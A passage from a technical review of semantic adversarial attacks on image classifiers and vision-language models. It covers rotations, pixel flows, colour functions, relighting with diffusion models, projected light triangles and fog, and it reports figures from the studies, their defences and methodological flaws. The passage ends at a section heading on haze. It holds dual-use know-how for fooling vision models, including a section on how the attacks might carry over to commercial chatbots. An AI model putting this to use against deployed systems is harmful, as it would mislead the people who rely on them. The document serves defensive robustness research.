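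Testing a classifier against rotation with only a gradient attack may therefore greatly overstate its robustness. For example, Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against pixel noise with a maximum-norm budget. It classified 80.21% of unaltered images correctly, but only 33.24% after the gradient search, 19.38% after the worst-of-ten attack and 6.02% after the grid search. The grid search fooled the network on about 92% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 97% for the ordinary network.

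On MNIST, training against pixel noise made the network more vulnerable to rotations and shifts. Under the grid attack, the ordinary network's accuracy was 26.02% and the noise-trained network's was 1.20%. With small shifts alone, accuracy was 89.80% for the ordinary network and 34.13% for the noise-trained one. When Engstrom and colleagues added pixel noise to rotated and shifted pictures, the losses in accuracy roughly added up, which again suggests that vulnerability to pixel noise is separate from vulnerability to rotations and shifts.

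### Training and voting against rotations

The obvious defence is to train on randomly rotated and shifted images. Engstrom and colleagues also tried a stronger version, worst-of-10 training. They ran the network on ten randomly rotated and shifted copies of each training image and trained on the copy with the highest loss. This makes training about six times slower. Searching a full grid of rotations and shifts for every image would have required hundreds of times as much computation.

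Their second defence, voting, is applied after training. The classifier makes several copies of the picture it receives, rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, and returns the most common label. The reasoning is that for most pictures only a few combinations of angle and shift cause an error, so the classifier should label most of the copies correctly.

| Defence | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid |
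|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.96% | 31.42% | 92.62% | 2.80% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 65.96% | 32.90% | 90.02% | 58.90% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 76.14% | 52.76% | 91.34% | 69.17% |
| Worst-of-10 training and voting | 74.92% | 56.45% | 93.38% | 77.33% |

Random training did well on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points and raised accuracy under attack by less than two. Worst-of-10 training preserved ordinary accuracy and raised accuracy under attack by more than 20 points. Voting added a small further gain. When training also covered a wider range of angles and shifts, CIFAR-10 accuracy under the grid attack reached 81.52%.

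Voting can lower accuracy, as it did on the ordinary MNIST network, where accuracy under the grid attack fell from 26.02% to 18.80%. If the attacker has already rotated an image by 30 degrees, some of the copies will be rotated by up to 45 degrees, which may be further than any image the network saw in training.

Even in the best ImageNet result, the attack succeeds about 25% of the time. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues later raised accuracy under the grid from 71.17% to 77.47%, without voting, by adding a penalty to worst-of-10 training when the model gives different outputs for two versions of the same image. None of these figures is a certificate, which would have to cover every angle between the grid points.

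### From one rotation to a flow of pixels

A rotation moves every pixel according to one rule. The stAdv attack, introduced in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), gives each pixel its own small movement. It assigns a pair of numbers (Δu, Δv) to every pixel of the new image, and the pixel takes its colour from the point at that offset in the original, again with bilinear interpolation. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the attack has 2,048 parameters. The full set of offsets, called a flow, can produce rotations and sideways shifts, as well as many gentle warps that no single angle can describe.

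So much freedom could scramble the picture, so the attack balances two aims. It looks for the flow f that minimises

L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f)

The first term is lowest when the classifier scores the attacker's chosen label above all others. The second measures how raggedly the pixels move. For each pair of neighbouring pixels p and q it adds

√((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²)

The smoothness penalty increases the more the movements of neighbouring pixels differ, so a flow that shifts the whole image sideways has zero penalty. The weight τ, normally 0.05, sets how much smoothness matters.

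With this many parameters, gradient-based optimisation works again. stAdv succeeded in 99.56% of attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with 93.16% ordinary accuracy, and in 98.84% of attacks on a larger network with 95.82% ordinary accuracy. Each attack targeted a particular wrong label. Xiao and colleagues plotted the flows and found that the largest movements tended to lie along the edges of the main object.

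This formula has no fixed range Θ. It penalises raggedness but does not forbid it, so the attack can distort a difficult image more until the label changes. This makes a success rate near 100% less surprising, and the realism of the images needs separate evidence. To test realism, Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online workers an attacked picture beside its original for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Over 2,740 answers on 600 ImageNet-style images, the workers picked the attacked one 47% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

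They also tested the images against a 3 by 3 averaging filter. It restored the correct label for 45% to 50% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with around 70% for images from the one-step pixel attack. When they treated the filter as part of the network and attacked the combination, the attack's success rate returned to nearly 100%, so the filter is useful mainly against an attacker who does not know about it.

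Training against pixel noise gave more protection than the filter did, but not much. A ResNet-32 that Xiao and colleagues trained with projected gradient descent still misclassified 49% of the stAdv images, compared with 21% of the images from a strong pixel-norm attack. When Laidlaw and Feizi later ran stAdv on their own CIFAR-10 network trained against pixel noise, its accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 16.0%.

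### One function for all colours

Laidlaw and Feizi's functional attack changes the colours of pixels, much as stAdv changes their positions. It replaces each pixel x_i with f(x_i), where f is a single function for the whole image, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. A pixel-norm attack instead replaces x_i with x_i + δ_i, where δ_i can differ for every pixel. The hue shift of Hosseini and Poovendran is a special case of the functional attack in which f adds one constant to the hue and another to the saturation.

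Their attack, ReColorAdv, stores f as a table that gives a new colour for each point on a 16 by 32 by 32 grid in a colour space, and it interpolates for the colours in between. The table has 16,384 points and 49,152 numbers, far more than the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. A small photograph may have almost no identical pixels, so without further limits a table this detailed could come close to changing each pixel separately.

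Laidlaw and Feizi limit the attack in two ways. No coordinate of a colour may move by more than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a smoothness penalty discourages the attack from moving similar colours in different directions. If green becomes lighter, for example, yellow-green should too. They also use a coarser grid along the brightness axis, because with a finer grid the attack sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

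The choice of colour space also mattered. They preferred CIELUV to ordinary red, green and blue (RGB). In CIELUV, the distance between two colours roughly matches how different the colours look to people. In one example, the RGB version left bright green blotches, while the CIELUV version looked more natural and was also the stronger attack.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 for networks that have the same architecture but were trained differently. Pixel noise has a maximum-norm budget of 8, and "flow" refers to stAdv.

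| Trained on | Unaltered | Colour function | Pixel noise | Flow | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Pixel-noise attacks | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| Colour-function attacks | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Flow attacks | 82.7% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| All three combined | 88.9% | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 3.6% |

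Training against pixel noise protected the network from ReColorAdv's colour function slightly better than training on the colour function itself. Hosseini and Poovendran measured 8.4% accuracy on a noise-trained network, but their hue shifts allow much larger changes, such as turning orange into blue. ReColorAdv can only change each colour slightly, so a network that tolerates small changes to every pixel will also tolerate many of these. Whether noise training protects against colour attacks therefore depends on how far the attack can change the colours.

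Unlike noise and recolouring, flows move the picture's content without needing new colours. Training on flows gave almost no protection from noise or recolouring, and training on either of those gave weak protection from flows.

The last column has a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose a greyscale image has two pixels, both with value 0.80. One attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.03, and another may darken or lighten the whole image by up to 10%. Together they can darken both pixels to 0.72 and then raise the first to 0.75. The noise attacker could not do this alone because the second pixel has moved by 0.08, and the darkening attacker could not because they must keep the two pixels equal. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that the combined attack can produce images that neither attacker could produce alone if the original image is not too dark and the permitted darkening is proportionally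 larger than the permitted noise.

They also found that a short search makes the defence look stronger than it is. Under the combined attack, the network trained on all three attacks kept 8.8% accuracy with 100 optimisation steps and 3.6% with 300.

Converting every picture to greyscale before classification did not stop ReColorAdv. An undefended greyscale network scored 4.1% against the attack. The function f can change how light a colour is, and that difference remains after conversion. Converting to greyscale also lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.2% to 88.3%.

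An attack can also use more parameters than two shifts but fewer than a table of 49,152 numbers. Adversarial Colour Enhancement, one of the attacks that *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) compares, adjusts the colours with a curve made of K straight pieces, much like the "curves" tool in photo-editing software. A larger K gives the attacker finer control over the colours.

### Letting the content decide which colours may change

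All these colour attacks treat a face and a curtain alike. Shamsabadi and colleagues designed ColorFool around the observation that people notice blue skin immediately but accept a curtain of any colour. The attack first runs a segmentation network to divide the picture into regions such as wall, person or tree. It classes people, vegetation, sky and water as sensitive regions.

The recolouring takes place in the Lab colour space, where L is lightness, a runs from green to red and b from blue to yellow. L never changes, which avoids the swapping of light and dark that a hue shift can cause. For each region, the attack draws a random shift in a and another in b:

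new colour = old colour + (n/N) · (0, shift in a, shift in b)

Here n is the trial number and N is the maximum number of trials, so early trials make smaller changes than later ones. The ranges for the random shifts depend on the region.

- People keep their colours.
- Vegetation may move only towards colours between green and yellow.
- Sky and water may move only towards colours between green and blue.
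- Everything else may take any colour.

Shamsabadi and colleagues took the ranges for the sensitive regions from earlier research on colourising black-and-white photographs. Like the attack of Hosseini and Poovendran, ColorFool needs only the classifier's predictions. The table shows how often images built to fool ResNet-50 changed the predictions of three ImageNet classifiers. The first row is an ordinary iterated pixel-norm attack.

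| Attack, built on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-norm | 87.3% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| Hosseini and Poovendran | 88.9% | 54.0% | 76.9% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% |

The rates in this table count every image whose label changed, including those the classifier misclassified before the attack, so they are not attack success rates in the usual sense.

Colour changes transferred to other networks far better than pixel noise did. Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that iterated pixel attacks overfit to the model they attack, while random recolouring does not. Some of the effect is probably due to AlexNet's weakness, since it classified only 51.7% of the clean images correctly and a weak classifier's predictions are easy to change. ColorFool images made to fool AlexNet changed ResNet-50's prediction only 11.4% of the time.

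ColorFool transfers less well than the cruder hue shift because it protects some regions to keep the image looking natural, while the hue shift recolours everything, including the regions that the classifier relies on. Shamsabadi and colleagues assessed naturalness with NIMA, a neural network trained to predict how people rate photographs. On ImageNet, ColorFool images scored 5.24, clean images 5.23 and hue-shifted images 4.80. But a version of ColorFool without any protected regions also scored 5.24, although the same paper calls its colours unrealistic. The scores are therefore weak evidence that ColorFool images look natural, and they do not show that protecting the sensitive regions worked.

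The rules also protect the image's appearance rather than its label. A lemon falls outside the four sensitive region types, so ColorFool may turn it orange or purple.

### Tests on newer models

Nearly all the classifiers above date from 2018 or earlier. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) includes a test of its defence on CLIP, used to label images without extra training for the task. The defence cleans up each image when it arrives, on the assumption that adversarial changes lie in fine detail and that a blurred copy of the image is trustworthy. Against an attack that pastes a small adversarial patch in a corner, CLIP was 57.3% accurate with this defence and 30.0% accurate with a rival defence.

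The defence left CLIP with 3.7% accuracy against a colour attack that bends each colour channel with a 64-piece curve and tunes the curves over 50 steps. Blurring does not remove the colour change, so the blurred copy that the defence relies on carries the attack too. The paper presents this as an open limitation. Hosseini and Poovendran predicted this weakness for cleaning filters in 2018, and it has now been measured on a much newer kind of model. The figure comes from one defence and one fairly flexible set of colour curves, so it is weak evidence of how CLIP would handle a gentle tint.

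For shifts, *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The attacker could move the picture by up to six pixels in each direction, a grid of 13 by 13 = 169 settings. Pixels that left one side came back in on the other, so the picture had no black edges and lost no content. The smaller of two baseline transformers lost 25% of its accuracy and the larger lost 14%. These are also the attack success rates, because the grid includes the unmoved picture. For comparison, shifts of up to 24 pixels, which left black edges, made Engstrom's ordinary ImageNet network misclassify about 20% of the images it had classified correctly.

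*Alias-Free ViT* proposes to fix this in the architecture, with a transformer whose output hardly changes when the image shifts, even by a fraction of a pixel. The larger version lost less than 1% of its accuracy and the smaller one 2%, on both the grid of whole-pixel shifts and a second grid with half-pixel steps.

Robustness to rotation has proved harder to build into a network. Yang and colleagues tested a network whose layers treat quarter turns and mirror images alike. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 93.39% to 16.85% under the grid of small rotations and shifts, because handling 90-degree turns does not make a network robust to 10-degree ones. Training the same network on randomly rotated images as well raised its accuracy under the grid to 71.64%. The transformer test shifted images without rotating them, but Engstrom and colleagues found that rotations did more harm than shifts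 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

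## Changes of lighting

A convincing change of lighting depends on the shapes in the picture, unlike a colour shift, which alters every pixel by a rule that ignores the scene. Moving a lamp to the left brightens the surfaces that face left and darkens others, so an attacker needs to know the shapes or have a program that can guess them. The earliest lighting attacks avoided this difficulty by using computer-generated scenes, where the shapes are part of the data.

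### Passing the gradient back to the lights

If the renderer is differentiable, the chain rule gives the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the lighting parameters. The classifier gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, and the renderer gives the rate at which each pixel changes with each lighting parameter. Multiplying the two rates and summing over all pixels gives the derivative of the loss for each parameter.

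Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, built a fast renderer of this kind by making three simplifying assumptions. Surfaces are matte and reflect light evenly in all directions. Light reflects off only one surface before reaching the camera. All sources are far away, so the same light reaches every part of the scene.

Under these assumptions, the lighting is a function that gives the amount of light arriving from each direction. Liu and colleagues describe it with spherical harmonics, a set of patterns on a sphere that work much as sine waves do in a Fourier series. The first pattern is uniform light from all sides. The next three tilt the light along one axis each, for instance adding light from above and removing it from below. Later patterns are progressively finer. Liu and colleagues used 49 patterns for each of the three colours, or 147 numbers in all. For one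 colour, the brightness of a pixel is

ρ · (U₁G₁(n) + U₂G₂(n) + … + U₄₉G₄₉(n))

Here ρ is the share of light the surface reflects, n is the direction the surface faces, and G_k(n) is the amount that pattern k adds to a surface facing that way. The coefficients U_k set the strength of each pattern and are the attacker's parameters θ. If U_k rises by a small amount, the pixel changes by ρ · G_k(n) times that amount.

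For the pattern that moves light from below to above, G is about 1.02 on a surface facing straight up, −1.02 on one facing straight down, and 0 on a vertical wall. For example, an image might have one pixel on a surface facing straight up and one on a surface facing straight down, both with ρ = 0.5. If the classifier's loss rises at a rate of 2 as the first pixel brightens and at a rate of 1 as the second darkens, the gradient for this pattern is 2 × 0.5 × 1.02 + (−1) × 0.5 × (−1.02), or about 1.53. The gradient is positive, so the attacker increases the light from above.

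The attacker repeats this step for all 147 numbers, then renders the scene again and recomputes the gradient. Liu and colleagues usually needed fewer than ten of these rounds, which took a few seconds.

The attack cannot produce a narrow spotlight or a sharp-edged patch of light because it builds the lighting from 49 smooth patterns. Liu and colleagues regard this limit as a safeguard against unrealistic lighting. They cite earlier work in computer graphics which found that the first few patterns reproduce the shading of matte objects to within about 1%.

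### What relit scenes did to older classifiers

Liu and colleagues attacked ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier from 2015. They chose camera positions and backgrounds so that the network initially classified each scene correctly. After they changed the lighting, its top label for a T-shirt was "miniskirt" at 28%, with "T-shirt" second at 21%. It labelled a street sign "water tower".

Relighting an object can cause large pixel changes. In one example, the relit image differs from the original by about 0.82 in maximum norm, roughly 52 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, but still looks like a lit object. A pixel-norm attack of the same size produces an obviously unnatural picture.

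They also restricted the light to natural skies, using a standard daylight model whose three parameters are the haziness of the air and two angles for the sun's position. They still found skies that fooled the network, but this was harder with so few parameters.

A single lighting condition can fool a classifier from several camera angles. Liu and colleagues took 500 views of an object that the network classified correctly, tuned the lighting on some of them to cause errors, and tested it on the rest. Lighting tuned on one view fooled the network in 29.4% of unseen views, and lighting tuned on five views fooled it in 64.2%. When they changed the object's shape instead, the rates were 0.6% and 3.6%. Lighting attacks also transferred between networks. Of 5,000 images built against a ResNet, 81.2% fooled AlexNet, 65.0% fooled VGG and 43.5% fooled DenseNet.

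Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, had found changes of lighting to be a much weaker attack. They rendered objects from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, and let the attacker change three inputs to the renderer: the surface map, which stores the direction the surface faces at each pixel; the illumination map, which stores the light arriving from each direction; and the material settings, which control how the object reflects light. They capped the change in any colour value at 18, on the scale from 0 to 255, to make the changes hard to see. The "change" columns give the root-mean-square change per pixel in thousandths, with colours scaled from 0 to 1.

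| What the attacker changed | AlexNet, success | AlexNet, change | ResNet-34, success | ResNet-34, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels directly | 100% | 5.7 | 99.6% | 5.1 |
| Surface directions | 89.3% | 10.8 | 88.4% | 9.3 |
| Illumination | 29.6% | 25.8 | 14.2% | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.9% | 25.8 | 3.4% | 55.2 |
| All three physical properties | 94.4% | 18.1 | 94.9% | 16.4 |

Zeng and colleagues attribute the low success rates to rendering, where one change to the light alters many pixels at once. The results for the surface map fit this explanation. The map has two numbers for every pixel, so altering it gives the attacker nearly as much freedom as changing the pixels directly, and these attacks succeeded almost as often.

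Most of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues probably comes from the different limits on how much pixels could change. A change of 18 out of 255 is about 0.07, less than a tenth of the change in the most extreme example from *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*. The two teams also used different renderers and networks, so the comparison is only rough. Changes of lighting seem to be a much stronger attack when the picture only has to look plausible than when it must look unchanged.

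For renderers that provide no gradient, Zeng and colleagues estimated it by rendering the scene twice for each parameter, with the parameter slightly raised and then slightly lowered, and dividing the difference in loss by the difference in the parameter. With the 3D program Blender, the lighting had only five parameters: the brightness of the general light, the brightness of one lamp and the lamp's position in three dimensions. A full gradient therefore took ten renderings. They also found adversarial scenes this way.

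They also tried the reverse, searching for physical changes that would reproduce an image altered by ordinary pixel noise. The search hardly reduced the mismatch. Either no such physical change exists or the search failed to find it, and both possibilities fit the view that computed pixel noise rarely occurs in natural scenes.

### Relighting a photograph

*When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Illumination Transformation Attack. Because a photograph comes without a 3D model, the attack relies on IC-Light to guess the shapes in it. IC-Light is a diffusion model trained to relight pictures; such models generate an image by removing noise step by step. It takes the photograph and a map of the desired light and returns a relit version.

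The attacker controls the map. It is the sum of N point lights, each with a position (x, y), an intensity I and a radius r:

F(z) = Σ I_i · exp(−‖z − (x_i, y_i)‖² / (2r_i²))

F(z) is the light at point z of the picture. A light with intensity 0.8 and radius 40 pixels adds 0.8 at its centre, 0.49 at 40 pixels away and 0.11 at 80. Liu, Ruan and colleagues normally used three lights (12 parameters in total), with intensities between 0.5 and 1 and radii between 10 and 50 pixels.

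They treated IC-Light as non-differentiable and searched these 12 numbers with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). CMA-ES keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over settings, rather than a single best setting, and moves the distribution towards the settings that work.

1. Draw 20 candidate settings from the distribution.
2. Squeeze each number into its allowed range. For the radius, the formula 30 + 20 · tanh(q) turns any number q into a value between 10 and 50.
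3. Relight the photograph with each candidate and run the classifier on the 20 results.
4. Rank the candidates by a score.
5. Move the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the better candidates. Stretch it along the directions in which they differed from the old centre, and adjust how far the next draw will spread.
6. Repeat for up to 200 rounds, stopping early if further progress looks unlikely.

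An attack can therefore take up to 4,000 relit versions of one photograph. It needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its internals.

### The score and its signs

The score has three parts. The adversarial loss, L_Adv, is the cross-entropy loss for the correct label, so it rises as the attack succeeds. The perceptual penalty, L_Perc, uses LPIPS to measure how different the relit picture looks from the original, and it is meant to prevent overexposed or very dark results. The spacing penalty, L_Dis, stops the lights from gathering in one place. For each pair of lights it adds

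max(0, 50 − distance between the two lights)

Two lights 30 pixels apart with equal intensity and radius add 20, while two lights 60 pixels apart add nothing.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues state that they maximise L_Adv, but their formula for the total score adds the penalties:

L_Adv + 0.1 · L_Perc + 0.01 · L_Dis

Maximising this sum would reward distorted pictures and crowded lights. Their published algorithm also sorts candidates from the lowest total upwards, as one does when minimising, and minimising the sum would push the classifier towards the correct label. An attacker who maximises has to subtract the penalties:

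L_Adv − 0.1 · L_Perc − 0.01 · L_Dis

Minimising the negative of this expression is equivalent. The attack does reduce accuracy, so Liu, Ruan and colleagues probably ran one of these consistent versions.

### Results on CLIP and on models that write text

Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested the attack on 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with ten for each of 30 kinds of object. The classifiers were four versions of CLIP from different developers, choosing among 80 labels. The letters B, L and G in their names indicate increasing size. The baselines were two older attacks, one that adds a shadow to part of the picture and one that adds patches of light like those sunlight makes. The table gives accuracy.

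| Images | OpenCLIP (B) | MetaCLIP (L) | EVA-CLIP (G) | OpenAI CLIP (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Natural-light patches | 94% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Shadow | 84% | 82% | 95% | 79% |
| Random relighting | 71% | 81% | 93% | 67% |
| Relighting after the search | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |

The researchers report an attack success rate of 54% for OpenCLIP, but this includes the 3% of images that the model got wrong before the attack. The rate is about 53% without those images.

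Random relighting alone causes much of the damage. OpenCLIP lost 26 points under random lights and 51 after the search, while OpenAI's CLIP lost 26 and 42. Some of this loss may have nothing to do with light, because IC-Light redraws the whole photograph and may blur or alter the object. Passing the photographs through IC-Light with their original lighting would separate the two effects, but the only reported baselines are untouched photographs and random lights.

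The pictures also look less natural than the originals. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated them on a four-point scale for visual naturalness, physical consistency and likelihood of tampering. The originals averaged 3.65 and the searched images between 2.11 and 2.17. On OpenCLIP, images from the shadow attack also scored 2.11, and those from the weaker natural-light attack scored 2.32. None of the three criteria directly measures whether the subject is still recognisable, which a semantic attack requires.

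The same relit photographs also misled models that write captions and answer questions about pictures. GPT-4 graded how well each caption matched the picture and whether each answer was correct.

| Model | Captions, original | Captions, after search | Answers, original | Answers, shadow | Answers, random relighting | Answers, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1% | 61.6% | 64% | 64% | 50% | 43% |
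| BLIP-2 with CLIP encoder (L) | 75.1% | 60.9% | 63% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| BLIP-2 with EVA-CLIP encoder (G) | 75.0% | 62.0% | 54% | 54% | 51% | 33% |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5% | 63.2% | 68% | 62% | 57% | 44% |

The older baselines lowered these models' caption scores by 0.4 to 6.7 points. Liu, Ruan and colleagues call the results transfer because they built each image against a CLIP model and then tested it on a model that generates text. But LLaVA, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP all use image encoders from the CLIP family, and the researchers tested each model on images built against its own type of encoder. This is much easier than transferring an attack to a model whose encoder is unknown.

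### Using the relighting model's gradient

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, relit photographs with the same IC-Light model but did take gradients through it. The model's steps are ordinary neural-network operations, which can be differentiated, so the obstacle that Liu, Ruan and colleagues described is probably the computation and memory required.

The LightD attack first shows the photograph to GPT-4o, which picks two colours and a direction. A program draws a smooth blend from one colour to the other, and IC-Light uses it as the light source. LightD then uses the gradient to adjust the two colours and their balance. Finally, it adjusts the blend pixel by pixel, averaging the gradient over five resized copies so that the result depends less on the exact resolution.

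The last step, adjusting the blend's pixels, causes most of the drop in caption quality. On BLIP-2, Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote. The score was 1.330 on the original photographs, 1.136 after adjusting only the colours and their balance, 0.868 after adjusting only the blend's pixels, and 0.811 after doing both. Once the attacker can change every pixel of the light source, the pattern no longer has to resemble any real lamp, and the attack loses the advantage of having a few meaningful parameters.

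GPT-4o contributed little, as the CIDEr score was 0.811 with its suggestions and 0.829 with random starting colours. GPT-4o was also instructed to suggest light that hides details and makes objects hard to tell apart, which conflicts with the aim of a natural picture. If the light hides the object from people too, the altered image is not an adversarial example.

LightD's advantage over earlier attacks depends on the model. The table shows CIDEr scores for captions of 1,000 COCO photographs, and a lower score means a stronger attack. EdgeFool exaggerates fine detail in the image.

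| Attack | CLIPCap | BLIP | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.094 | 1.355 | 1.330 |
| Hue shift of Hosseini and Poovendran | 0.463 | 0.840 | 0.835 |
| ColorFool | 0.590 | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| EdgeFool | 0.200 | 0.619 | 0.899 |
| LightD | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.811 |

LightD, which uses a diffusion model and two rounds of optimisation, reduced BLIP-2's accuracy on COCO question answering from 56.8% to 40.3%, only slightly more than a hue shift, which reduced it to 42.9%. On DAQUAR, a set of questions about indoor scenes, the hue shift was the stronger attack on BLIP-2.

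Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that LightD does best on naturalness, which they measured with NIQE, an automatic image-quality score in which lower is better. In the BLIP-2 captioning test, the original photographs scored 9.5 and the attacked ones 8.4. A measure that rates attacked photographs above real ones is weak evidence that viewers would find the attacked ones natural. In the BLIP captioning test, the originals scored better, at 5.8 against 9.8 for LightD.

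### Light on real objects

The lighting changes described so far are simulated. Other researchers have changed the lighting on real objects. Some project a computed pattern onto an object or scene. Others aim a laser beam to create a small, very bright region, cast a shadow over part of the object, or direct reflected light onto it. Another group studied ordinary patches of sunlight. These studies found that these changes can make image models fail, but most of them attacked older convolutional networks, often ones that read traffic signs. Liu, Ruan and colleagues note that many of the methods weaken in bright surroundings, where the existing light drowns out the added light.

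Liu, Tao and colleagues, who built the differentiable renderer, tested a defence under real lighting. They trained a network in three ways on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. They then photographed oranges in a laboratory under many projected lighting patterns and tested the network on 500 of the photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on the 500 photographs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
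| CIFAR-100 and 100 rendered images in random light | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 and 100 rendered images in adversarial light | 65.8% |

All three versions scored about 77% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test, so the gain did not come with a loss of general accuracy. But the photographs used to measure the gain contain only oranges, so a network that had just become more likely to answer "orange" would also have scored higher on them. This would barely have affected its score on the ordinary test, where only 1% of the images are oranges. The researchers call the experiments preliminary.

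The most recent study, *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), combines a computer search with a test on real objects. It uses a single half-transparent coloured triangle. Nine numbers describe the triangle: two for position, one for size, three for colour and three for the angles that fix its corners on a circle. The circle's radius is at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so the triangle covers no more than about 5% of a square picture.

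A genetic algorithm searches these numbers. It keeps 50 candidate triangles, selects those that do best, mixes their settings and makes random changes, for up to 200 generations. The score to minimise is

log(p + a tiny constant) − H

Here p is the probability of the correct label and H is the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the probability is spread over many labels. The signs are consistent, since lowering this score reduces the model's confidence both in the correct label and overall.

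Zhao and colleagues tested the digital version on the same 300 COCO photographs that Liu, Ruan and colleagues used, and the triangle was a far more effective attack than relighting the whole scene.

| Images | OpenCLIP (B) | MetaCLIP (L) | EVA-CLIP (G) | OpenAI CLIP (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illumination Transformation Attack | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Coloured triangle | 29% | 23% | 36% | 11% |

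The share of questions answered correctly fell to 26% for LLaVA-1.6, 15% for InstructBLIP, and 6% and 10% for the two versions of BLIP-2. EVA-CLIP, the largest classifier, lost 62 points to the triangle. Liu, Ruan and colleagues had suggested that larger models might resist changes of light better, partly because EVA-CLIP had lost only 14 points in an earlier test.

A triangle added by software only approximates light. In the digital test, the triangle could be any colour, including black. If the program blends colours in the usual way, a black triangle darkens the object beneath it, which a lamp cannot do. Part of the digital result may therefore come from partly covering the object rather than lighting it.

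In the physical test, Zhao and colleagues projected coloured triangles onto household objects and filmed them for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. They used only colours that their equipment could produce. Models mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control, and one captioned a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink". The researchers picked these frames to show successful attacks, so the examples show that such errors happen but not how often. They also measured the share of video frames that each CLIP model got wrong, and the ranking differed from the digital test. EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP had high error rates, while OpenAI's CLIP, the weakest model in the digital test, had a low one. Digital results may therefore be a poor guide to which model will fail under real light, although the number of filmed objects was small.

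The fixed camera made the attack easier, because Zhao and colleagues tuned each triangle on footage from the same position. A moving camera would probably weaken a projected triangle, since in the 2018 rendered scenes, lighting tuned on one view fooled the network in fewer than a third of the other views.

### Current commercial models

No one appears to have published a test of optimised lighting on a current commercial model. All three studies from 2025 and 2026 attacked openly available models, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o served only to choose colours or grade results. The newest text-generating model they attacked, LLaVA-1.6, dates from early 2024.

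The results on open models do not carry over directly to commercial chatbots. The Illumination Transformation Attack and the triangle search both need the model's probability for the correct label, but commercial chatbots often return only text. An attacker could build the images on an open model and hope they transfer, but the successful transfers to LLaVA and BLIP-2 relied on image encoders of the same type, and outsiders usually do not know which encoder a commercial model uses. Random relighting is the easiest of these changes to try because it needs neither probabilities nor a search. On its own, it lowered LLaVA-1.6's question-answering score by 14 points.

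## Fog, rain and snow

Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A realistic fog attack therefore needs the distance to every part of the scene, which a photograph doesn't record. Rain and snow attacks add small streaks or flakes to the image, and the attacker can choose their brightness and, in some attacks, the direction they fall.

### How fog changes a pixel

Graphics programs usually add fog with a formula called the atmospheric scattering model:

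observed colour = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−β · d)

J is the pixel's colour in clear air, d is the distance to the object the pixel shows, and β is the density of the fog. A is the light that the fog scatters towards the camera, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

With A = 0.9, β = 0.05, a distance of 20 and colours running from 0 to 1, t is exp(−1), or about 0.37. A dark pixel of 0.2 then appears as 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.63, or about 0.64. A lighter pixel of 0.6 appears as about 0.79, so the contrast shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.15. The dark pixel has changed by 0.44, 28 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

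| Distance | t | A pixel of 0.2 appears as | A contrast of 0.4 shrinks to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

The atmospheric light A adds the same amount to two pixels at the same distance, so it changes their brightness but not the contrast between them. Only the fog density and the distance reduce that contrast.

Fog that thickens with distance can also reverse which of two pixels is brighter. For example, a grey pixel with brightness 0.6 at distance 5 becomes 0.67, while a dark pixel with brightness 0.2 at distance 60 becomes 0.87. A flat veil, which mixes the same share of one colour into every pixel, cannot do this.

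### Haze with two parameters, and haze with thousands

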